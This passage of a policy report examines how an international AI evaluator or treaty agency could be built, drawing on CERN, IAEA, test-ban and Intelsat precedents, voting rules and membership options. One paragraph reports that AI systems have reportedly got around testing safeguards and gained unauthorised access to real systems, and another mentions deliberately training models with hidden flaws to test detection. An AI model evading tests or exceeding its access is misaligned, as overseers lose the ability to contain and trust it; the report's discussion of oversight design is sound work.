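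Even publicly owned machines would depend on a few suppliers. The European Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Buying from two of these companies would protect the laboratory against a shortage at one of them, but not against an American export restriction. Members may also press for contracts to go to their own companies. The laboratory could resist some of that pressure by publishing its technical requirements before it asks for bids.

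### Protecting model weights and replacing old chips

If closed models stayed on their developers' servers during testing, the laboratory would use its own computers for the simulated networks, the grading and the records. It would need its largest machines mainly for open-weight models. Any developer that sent a closed model's weights would want them on an isolated system that no other customers used and very few staff could access.

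A gigafactory would be a poor place for that system. EuroHPC's minimum requirements do not include handling classified information, so classified cyber or biological tests would have to run elsewhere. The rules are also meant to shield data from non-EU law. This would reassure European users, but the American government is unlikely to let a developer store unreleased weights beyond the reach of American law.

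The laboratory's computers would also become outdated much faster than physics equipment. CERN's newer machines still receive particles from an accelerator completed in 1959, but an AI chip may be a poor choice for frontier work within a few years. As models grow, old chips may lack the memory to run them at a useful speed, even if the chips still work.

The founders should budget from the start for replacing chips. If 1,000 chips cost $40 million with their servers and networking, and lasted four years, replacing them would take $10 million a year, excluding electricity and staff. That equals the reported annual budget of the American national institute. Governments often find it easier to fund a new facility than its upkeep, so the laboratory should set the money aside each year and replace about a quarter of its chips at a time. It could give the old chips to members for training staff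 and testing smaller models.

### Whether a body that builds models can judge others

Building models would make the laboratory's staff better evaluators. They would learn how training choices affect behaviour, and could train a model with a hidden flaw to check whether their tests detect it. Researchers who have trained large models may also prefer to work at a laboratory where they can keep doing so.

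A laboratory that built frontier models, however, would compete with the companies it evaluated. OpenAI or DeepSeek would have good reason to refuse it access to their weights and training methods, and every harsh report would look like an attempt to help its own product. Member governments that had spent billions on a joint model might also want it to score well. Separate teams and locked rooms could protect trade secrets, but the same governments and director would still have an interest in the outcome.

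CERN offers little guidance on whether an evaluator should also build models, because it does not certify other countries' accelerators. A workable rule would let the evaluator train models for research, up to a fixed amount of computing well below the frontier, but forbid it to sell or license them for general use. Countries that want to build a frontier model together could set up a separate organisation with its own director and budget, and give the evaluator the same access to its models that they ask of private companies.

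## Founding a treaty agency that sets standards and verifies them

A shared laboratory can test only the models that developers and governments let it have. Governments would need a treaty to oblige states to open their data centres or to stop a dangerous project, and probably an agency to check that states comply. One treaty creating an AI organisation already has 38 signatories, but it imposes no such duties.

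### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there. Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos were among the first to sign. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

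Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analyses the agreement article by article. Under Article 3, WAICO is to:

- match supply and demand for AI among its members
- help members build their capacity in AI
- align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- support joint research and open-source software
- promote global governance of AI alongside the UN's work
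- cooperate with other international organisations

The agreement also lists addressing the risks of AI among WAICO's purposes, but none of these functions is to test models, inspect data centres or check whether members follow a standard. WAICO could therefore adopt a standard for evaluating frontier models but have no way to find out who met it. WAICO is also limited to civilian AI.

WAICO has a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and two thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would then be enough if nobody abstained. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, and Magliveras worries that WAICO could start that small. With three members, two would have to attend and both would have to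 agree, because one vote out of two is less than two thirds. Magliveras calculates instead that a single vote could carry a decision.

China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). 经济日报's commentary *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) says China was the first member to ratify and its government was working to get the organisation running. Russia's prime minister then signed a resolution accepting the agreement, as Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November.

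It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* dates both the agreement and Russia's own resolution to 26 November, but the date is probably the resolution's. Russia would be only the second state to ratify, so the agreement still needs a third ratification unless another member has ratified with little publicity.

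Some lawyers hoped for a stronger organisation. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University, argues for a WAICO that would monitor compliance and have a "Frontier Model Evaluation Facility" under a separate protocol. The signed agreement lets the Council create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a testing facility without amending the treaty, though members would have no duty to give the facility access to a model. The facility could start by testing the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

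### What other governments and scientists have asked for

Two months after the Shanghai ceremony, another group of governments asked for the powers that WAICO lacks. The President of Finland published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September with the names of 22 leaders and ministers, from 20 states and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Norway, but not those of the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa backed the call and had also signed the WAICO agreement, so at least three governments see no conflict between the two.

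The Call asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that can set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

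The signatories left most of the difficult terms undefined. They asked companies for "mandatory" testing without saying which law would make it mandatory. Verification could mean checking that a company has tested its model, that a state regulates its companies, or that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model, and each would need different inspectors. The Call sets no threshold or deadline, and it doesn't say who would do the measuring or what states should do once they have met. This vagueness probably made the text easier to sign, but a treaty's drafters would have to settle all these points.

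In October 2026 scientists wrote a letter asking for a body with a narrower job, covering containment standards and incident reporting. Containment means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer or evaluator has put it. To explain the urgency, the Call's signatories write that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. States could agree to report such escapes without first agreeing on how capable a model may be.

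Treaties on reporting have an encouraging precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation two days later. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention on early notification that September, and it entered into force in October, after three states had accepted it. The convention requires a state to warn others of an accident that could spread significant radiation across its borders. An AI incident, however, might leave traces only in a company's private logs, where other countries' instruments would not detect it. A reporting treaty for AI would need national laws that make companies report incidents to their governments, and protection for employees who report what a company hides.

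### Three detailed designs

Researchers have worked out what a treaty might contain in much more detail than governments have. Belfield's plan starts with national law. States would regulate training runs according to how much computing power they use. Developers might have to assess risks, get approval before training and pass another check before release, while data centres would report how their customers use them. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would impose the restrictions on chip imports described earlier.

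Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a conditional AI safety treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers could build models above an agreed computing threshold only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of national institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. This design could begin with existing staff, but the institutes are far from having the power to pause development. The British institute cannot even compel a company to hand over a model for testing.

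*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes the strictest of the designs. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the development of more dangerous AI until it can continue safely. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and keep it where inspectors can monitor it.

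The number 16 looks very low, but a calculation shows the reason for it. On the earlier assumption that an H100 achieves 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, the time a group of chips needs to reach the ban is:

time = 10²⁴ / (number of chips × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) seconds

For 16 chips, this comes to about five years. For 1,000 chips, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building, it is 29 days. A treaty that ignored clusters of that size would leave an easy way to cheat. But monitoring all the smaller clusters would bring inspectors into many universities and ordinary companies.

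| | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Conditional AI safety treaty | Agreement to prevent premature superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Computing power used in training | Training above an agreed computing threshold | Monitoring from 10²² operations, ban above 10²⁴ |
| **Obligations** | States regulate training, data centres and release | Developers accept audits of models, security and governance | States register chips, limit training and stop dangerous research |
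| **Verification** | An agency monitors and certifies national systems | A network of national institutes oversees the audits | Chip tracking, inspections and checks on what chips are doing |
| **Penalty** | Loss of access to advanced chips | A pause in development | Escalating measures against a state that breaks the limits, with force as a last resort |

All three designs use computing power as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But computing power is a crude guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually lets through more dangerous models. Evaluations would help an agency decide when to lower the threshold.

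The designs also need different amounts of political agreement. National institutes could practise the conditional treaty's audits now with willing companies. Belfield's chip agreement could begin with the few countries that make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The agreement's limit on training computation is also far below current practice. The hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model used earlier to estimate computing costs would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is 36 times the limit.

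### How the IAEA gained its powers

The IAEA was much more limited at its founding than it is today, when its inspectors can arrive at short notice. People who want an "IAEA for AI" often have today's version in mind. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, mainly as a way to share nuclear technology for peaceful use. States adopted its statute in October 1956. The statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from five nuclear powers and suppliers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada), and entered into force in July 1957.

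The statute allowed inspections, but generally only of projects that the IAEA had helped or that states had volunteered. The agency's first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, made the agency's powers much broader. It required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five recognised nuclear powers were exempt, although each later volunteered some sites.

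That exemption would defeat the purpose of an AI agency. The IAEA was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, so it could do useful work without inspecting those that already had it. An AI evaluator needs to examine the most capable models, and American and Chinese companies develop most of them.

IAEA inspectors check a country's nuclear accounts much as an auditor checks a shop's stock. For each plant, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

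M = B + R − S − E

B is the stock at the start of the period, R is what the plant received, S is what it shipped out and E is the stock inspectors find at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg. M is then 10 kg, which is more than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. But if the measurements are uncertain by 1% of the plutonium received, or 80 kg, the missing 10 kg could easily be measurement error. The agency therefore also uses cameras and seals to check that nobody has moved any material.

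Inspectors could count AI chips the same way, and more exactly, since each chip can have a serial number. The count would show how much computing a country could do, but not how it had used the chips. The same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one, so inspectors would also need usage records or a device that checks what the chips are running.

The equation fails for model weights because a thief can copy them without anything going missing. A model's abilities are even harder to measure because they depend on prompts, tools and how hard the evaluator tries. The IAEA is a good precedent for checking declarations about chips but a weak one for judging models, because it offers no method for measuring abilities. It verifies that states have not diverted nuclear material, but its safety standards for reactors are mostly recommendations, and its safety experts visit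 when a government invites them.

Even exact accounts cover only what a state declares. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. In 1997, four decades after the statute, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, with as little as two hours' notice when they are already at a site. They can also take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. States choose whether to accept the protocol, and more than 140 have brought it into force.

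The IAEA cannot punish a state by itself, but its board can report a breach to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had given other governments years of warning, but the warning did not stop the programme.

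### How scientists built the test-ban system before the treaty

By contrast, technical work on the ban on nuclear test explosions began long before countries agreed to it. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect underground tests together. Its members had to find out whether seismic stations in many countries, with different equipment, could work as one system, and they could do this without agreeing that anyone should stop testing.

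The group ran three large trials. In 1984, countries mostly exchanged short summaries of the signals their stations had recorded. In 1991, they also exchanged the recorded waveforms so analysts elsewhere could examine them. In the third trial, which began in 1995, stations sent data continuously to a single centre in the United States. Negotiations on the treaty had started in 1994, so diplomats could write its monitoring rules around a system that was already partly working.

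The scientists had a signal that they could measure from other countries. In hard rock, the seismic magnitude m of a well-coupled explosion is roughly:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Y is the explosive yield in kilotons. One kiloton gives a magnitude of about 4.5, and 100 kilotons gives about 6. The scientists could therefore estimate in advance which explosions a network would detect and how cheating would affect detection. A bomb in a very large underground cavity can produce a signal about 70 times weaker, which would lower the magnitude of a one-kiloton test to roughly 2.6 and make it harder to find among small earthquakes and mining blasts.

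India blocked the finished treaty in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. To enter into force, the treaty needs ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors at the time. It is still not in force because nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

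The signatories created a preparatory commission in November 1996. It has since built about 90% of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and its stations detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Member states receive the data and the commission's analysis, but they judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. The commission can operate the network, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

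Governments could copy this for AI by founding a preparatory commission, with staff, secure rooms and a budget, as soon as they sign a treaty. The commission could evaluate models by consent and rehearse inspections while parliaments debate ratification. The Network's joint exercises resemble the early seismic trials, but so far they have tested methods on models that anyone can download. In a better rehearsal, several institutes would try to verify one developer's account of a training run while the developer deliberately hid something.

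The comparison is limited because AI training is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion even if the state responsible does not cooperate. A training run uses electricity and produces heat, but so do many ordinary data centres, and it emits no signal that would identify the model. An AI monitoring system would therefore rely more on access inside each country, so a state's refusal to ratify would damage it more.

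### Choosing what the treaty covers and when its duties begin

A narrow treaty is easier to conclude and verify. A treaty on incident reporting would need a secure way to exchange reports and a few experts to read them. A treaty limiting training would need chip records, inspectors and a way to handle military data centres. WAICO's restriction to civilian AI avoids arguments with defence ministries, but a limit on training that exempted military projects would leave an obvious gap. IAEA safeguards have a similar gap, because a state can withdraw nuclear material from inspection for uses such as submarine reactors. Drafters of an AI treaty could require states to declare how many chips their military facilities hold without revealing what the facilities do, although the two largest AI powers might refuse even that.

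A treaty could set one threshold for computing power before training and another for measured ability afterwards. Developers would have to notify the agency of any planned training run above a certain size. A finished model that passed an agreed test, such as breaking into a defended network without help, would require a review and a meeting of states. Each threshold would catch some models that the other missed. If the agency relied on ability alone, a developer could avoid a meeting by testing badly or not at all.

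A technical committee should be able to change the treaty's numerical thresholds without a new round of ratifications. In civil aviation, states that do not follow an international standard must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization of the difference, a duty that Völkerrechtsblog credits with creating a culture of compliance. New AI test standards could similarly take effect automatically unless a state gave notice that it would not apply them. Changes to limits on training should instead require a vote that binds every member, because the states most likely to opt out are those whose companies want to exceed the limits.

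Ratification rules have mattered a great deal to how quickly earlier treaties entered into force.

| Treaty | Ratifications or acceptances required | Time from opening for signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 18, including three of five named states | 9 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The US, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | 20 months |
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | 3 | 1 month |
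| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
| WAICO agreement | 3 | Two approvals reported in four months |

A treaty that needs few ratifications gets its agency started, but the agency may lack authority over the countries that matter. Letting any one of 44 states block the treaty is clearly worse. An AI treaty could take effect in two stages. Ten ratifications, say, would create the agency and bring its rules on standards and incident reports into force. Limits on training and compulsory inspections would begin only when both the United States and China had ratified. Neither country could then prevent the agency from starting, and neither would have to accept limits that did not bind the other.

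### Inspections and the response to a breach

Routine inspections could check registered chips and the records of large training runs. Deciding who can order an inspection of an undeclared site is harder. Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to vote for one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The chemical weapons rule suits AI better, since a developer could delete records or move a model while diplomats looked for votes. To discourage frivolous requests, an AI treaty could require the accusing state to submit its evidence, and to pay for the inspection if the request was clearly abusive.

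Inspectors would also need a specific question to answer, such as "Did these chips perform a training run above the limit in the past 90 days?" That might have a checkable answer, whereas "Is this site dangerous?" would lead to endless argument. The agency should report its measurements and its confidence in them, and let the member states decide whether they amount to a breach, as the test-ban commission does with seismic events.

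The response to a breach should depend on what the state or company did. A late declaration might lead to a deadline and extra inspections. If a company ignored a safety limit, its government would have to stop the project and show inspectors that it had. A state that hid a large training run could lose access to chips, to other members' markets and to the agency's restricted findings. The treaty should make some of these consequences automatic. Referring every breach to the UN Security Council would not work against the United States or China, since each has a veto there.

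Automatic penalties also make false alarms more dangerous. A state that expected to lose its chip supply over a disputed measurement might refuse to join. The treaty could allow a second team to repeat the measurement within a few days while the suspected project is paused. The pause should have a fixed end date, or a rival could use accusations to hold back another country's developers. Scher and colleagues would also allow force as a last resort against an attempt to build superintelligence. That might deter a state that sanctions would not stop, but it could also start a war over mistaken evidence, particularly while inspectors cannot reliably tell one large computing job from another.

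## Who joins, who votes and who pays

The first members of an international evaluator will decide who can join later, how to count votes and who pays. Who they are also affects which models the evaluator can access. Politicians and companies have suggested starting with an American-led group, a coalition of middle powers, the G20 or the whole United Nations. "Middle powers" here means countries with real economic and diplomatic weight that are well behind the United States and China in AI.

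### A group led by the United States

OpenAI has promoted an American-led body since at least May 2026, when it supported one that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In June, Sam Altman of OpenAI raised the idea of a standards forum at a lunch with heads of government during the G7 summit in France, as Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports. At the same lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that cooperation on access to frontier models and trade in chips should exclude China, according to a CNBC source cited by PYMNTS (2026). The two companies therefore agreed on who should lead but disagreed about including China.

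Altman set out his plan for a US-led international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. Government representatives, independent technical experts and others would set standards and analyse what models can do and how dangerous they are. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) adds that the forum would make AI available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules.

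The best reason to start with the United States is that no other founder can give an evaluator early access to American models and permission for foreign staff to test them. But Washington can also withdraw both, as Britain learned in September. Members that depended on American permission might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed an American company.

OpenAI's later plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, would require less of governments. It proposes a way to coordinate national and international standards, along with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. The measurements would include progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build their successors. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* lists eight countries whose existing networks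 the plan would use: India, Japan, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore and South Korea.

OpenAI's proposed standards would not create licences or compulsory reviews before release. Each country would decide whether to write them into law, and CAISI would coordinate the work, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026). Governments could accept this plan more easily than a body with power over companies, but a developer that failed a test would face consequences only if a country imposed them. OpenAI has an interest in the design of a body that would evaluate its own models.

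Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer if the standards are enforceable and governments and civil society help write them. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the United States needs credible standards at home if it is going to lead abroad. The accord that American companies signed later that month is voluntary, so the country does not yet have much of a model to offer others.

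### A coalition of middle powers

*Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, October 2026) suggests that the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models may be a sign that middle powers are learning to coordinate. Norway and Finland led the Call, and its signatories include democracies such as Canada and non-democracies such as the United Arab Emirates. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has also asked like-minded countries to form coalitions to build and govern AI. Britain did not sign the Call, but the article argues that Britain should help coordinate these countries and take a leading role in AI security.

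Such a coalition could start without permission from the United States or China. If Britain joined, it would have an experienced testing institute from the start. Few of its members would have a frontier developer to protect, which would make their findings easier for others to trust.

Without a group of their own, these countries tend to join American ones. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* gives the example of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France at first opposed it. European governments could similarly disagree about an evaluator.

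The coalition's main weakness is that it would need consent to test closed models before release. It could make that consent more likely by becoming unusually good at testing. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) lists specialising in one part of the AI supply chain as one of four approaches for middle powers.

Some members would also worry about offending the United States. In April, when Britain announced its plans to work with other middle powers, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said nobody should see the plans as weakening Britain's relationship with Washington, according to Reuters. A coalition would probably lose members if joining it meant siding against the United States.

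### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails:

- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
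- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. So far the compact is only a British proposal, as EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) points out.

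The advantages of starting with the G20 are that it includes both the United States and China, is small enough for leaders to negotiate in one room, and has founded an institution before. At the London summit of April 2009, its leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, and did so without a treaty. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says that Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, who hosted that summit.

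*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argued in December that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the compact. Its finance ministers couldn't agree on a communiqué in September 2026, so they issued a chair's statement instead. China objected to four paragraphs, on energy trade, economic imbalances and debt. It accepted the paragraph on AI, according to Bociurkiw's *Tantrum Diplomacy, Now With Footnotes*, but that paragraph described AI as a general-purpose technology, which is much easier to accept than letting outsiders check a company's models.

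An evaluator should have its own membership list, so that the host of a summit cannot exclude a country from the evaluator's work. Hammond explains in *US G20 diplomacy gears up amid global concerns* that the United States did not invite South Africa to this year's G20 meetings, although South Africa is a full member, and gave Poland a seat.

British officials may not expect everyone to join. One person familiar with the discussions told Politico that Britain needed something close to a "coalition of the willing". Some in the government favour two stages. The G20 would first agree on technical standards, which companies could largely supervise themselves, and a formal agreement on regulation would come later. The United States, China or both would probably resist the formal agreement. If they did, the compact, though begun at a G20 summit, could become a coalition of middle powers.

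Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until November 2027, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But Andrew Strait, who worked at the AI Security Institute until August, told Politico that fully developed standards would take years. Britain could save time by offering the institute's existing methods to any G20 member that wants to try them in early 2027.

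Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law. Britain is therefore asking other countries to support independent checks that it cannot require at home. Even a narrow law on access for evaluators would make the proposal more convincing.

### Every member of the United Nations

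Starting with all 193 UN members would give a vote to countries where people use AI but no company builds frontier models. Those countries can suffer as much as any other from a cyber attack or a faulty model. They would also be more likely to accept warnings from an evaluator they had helped to found.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that participants in the meetings of summer 2026, which included the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluation beyond the national institutes. They also wanted more data on how people use AI, but saw obstacles to collecting it.

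Negotiations among 193 governments are slow, however, and Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. Supporters of the body could draft its founding text, budget and staff list before a crisis comes. But a crisis might also frighten governments into adopting a bad design.

Even a universal organisation would need a small group to run tests and keep dangerous findings secret. It makes more sense for a smaller group to start the evaluator and let any UN member join on published terms.

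### What the American and Chinese governments want

On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His objection is partly about competition. In September he had called fears about AI a hoax and rejected a slowdown that might let China gain ground, as Mint reported.

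A government can oppose regulation and still support measurement. The American government tests models itself, belongs to the Network and has asked developers for early access. It might accept an international body that compares tests and publishes methods, but it would be much less likely to accept one that could delay an American release.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, said in Shanghai on 17 July that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not "a solo performance by a single country". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also warned against stretching the idea of national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's. After the dispute at the G20 finance meeting, China's foreign ministry called for coordination based on consensus and equal participation.

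On those terms, China would find it hard to join a forum led by the United States, even if Altman offered it a seat. It would more easily accept equal participation, but deciding by consensus would let China and the United States each block findings about their own models. China already has the World AI Cooperation Organization, so it can wait for a better offer.

Both governments would probably object to a body whose purpose was to slow AI development. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, Chinese state media called the proposal a disguised attempt to contain China, according to Exame. Both governments would have less reason to object to an evaluator that at first only measured models.

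### Including China or the United States without full membership

A country can attend meetings as an observer, without a vote. The United States became an observer at CERN in 1997, when it agreed to contribute $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider. It could have a similar relationship with an evaluator founded by middle powers. A separate agreement would cover access to American models, and the United States would not be bound by the members' votes.

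A company that attends as an observer could easily have more influence than a voting member if it controls the models. The rules should therefore let observers comment on methods but keep them out of discussions of their own results. The access agreement should also last several years, so that a company can't threaten to end it before each report.

Scientists can take part in a personal capacity when their governments do not. The UN's scientific panel already works this way. Chinese and American researchers could design tests together, check each other's statistics and try the tests on open-weight models. Neither government would have to recognise the evaluator. But the researchers could not commit their governments, and export controls might keep the Chinese members from working with closed American models. They might also need official permission to travel.

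For China, separate bodies that recognise each other's tests are probably the most realistic option. A Western evaluator and a Chinese one could test the same American and Chinese open-weight models and exchange full transcripts. If their results repeatedly agreed, each could accept the other's reports on that kind of test. They would not need a common budget or council, and each could keep its secrets.

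Even if the two bodies agreed on open models, either might still misreport results for an unreleased model from its own country. Each could reduce this risk by letting the other choose some of the questions and repeat the tests after release. If a model's score then changed sharply, they would have a specific disagreement to investigate.

### How voting rules create vetoes

Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member objects. This reassures countries that fear being outvoted, but it gives every member a veto. If each state has one vote, members are treated as equals, but a majority of small countries could commit large ones to costs they did not want. Weighted voting gives some members more votes, usually because they pay more or use the organisation more.

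Suppose one member holds 40% of the votes and a decision needs two thirds of all votes. The other members hold only 60%, so they cannot pass anything without it. In general, a member with share *s* has a veto when:

1 − *s* < *q*

Here *q* is the share of votes needed to pass a decision. With *s* = 0.40 and *q* = 0.667, the left side is 0.60 and the member has a veto. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States can block the most important decisions alone with about 16.5% of the votes, because those decisions require 85%.

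A veto does not let a member pass its own proposals. If three other members hold 20% each, the member with 40% needs two of them to reach two thirds. If the requirement were lowered to 60%, the three smaller members could pass a decision together, and the largest member would need only one of them to pass its own.

The founders could avoid this problem by requiring a majority of both members and contributions. In formal votes, the council of the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, needs the support of 60% of participants and of donors who provide 60% of contributions. This rule prevents small countries from spending large donors' money against the donors' will, and a few donors from running the fund by themselves.

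An evaluator could use such a double majority for its budget. It could adopt a new test standard if a scientific committee approved the method and two thirds of members, with one vote each, then voted in favour. No government should vote on a test result. The founders should bar a developer's home state from voting on whether to test that developer's model, because weighted voting could give that state a veto.

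### Intelsat's temporary bargain

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat, an organisation founded to run a global network of communications satellites, started out dominated by the United States and later reduced that country's power. In August 1962 the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company that was to build the network with other countries. The United States then negotiated with Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they signed interim agreements in August 1964. The United States left out the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to insist on one state, one vote.

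Each member's quota set its share of the investment and its votes. Quotas depended on expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. The annex to the agreement gave the United States 61%. (Forethought's figure of 60.1% appears to have two digits reversed.) The European members had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%.

Important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5, so the United States also needed some European support. For certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Those three countries could then supply all of it, so Europe could no longer block the decision. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

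The agreement also capped new members' combined share of the votes at 17%, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion as they joined. The American share could therefore fall from 61% to no lower than about 50.6% (61 × 0.83), which was still a majority.

In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent agreements later. Talks began in February 1969, and members settled the text in May 1971. It opened for signature that August and took effect in February 1973. The text capped the American vote at 40%, gave each state one vote in a new assembly, and ended COMSAT's management of the system after a transition.

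A cap of 40% would still have given the United States a veto over decisions that needed two thirds. The 1971 agreement therefore gave the board of governors a second way to decide. A proposal could pass with two thirds of the weighted votes and the support of at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could then block a decision only if at least three other governors also withheld their support.

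### Copying Intelsat for advanced AI

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Forethought argues that the United States would join only if it kept primary control, and that weighted votes with special majorities could still give its allies real influence. A few countries would sign an interim agreement first, and others could join later with less access to the technology.

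Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* turns this into a draft treaty. A small group of democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and nobody could train frontier models outside it. The paper describes its proposal as a best guess. A rival plan, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would instead encourage people in many countries to own shares in the companies that develop AGI. Shareholders might receive some of the profits, but their governments would still need someone to test the models.

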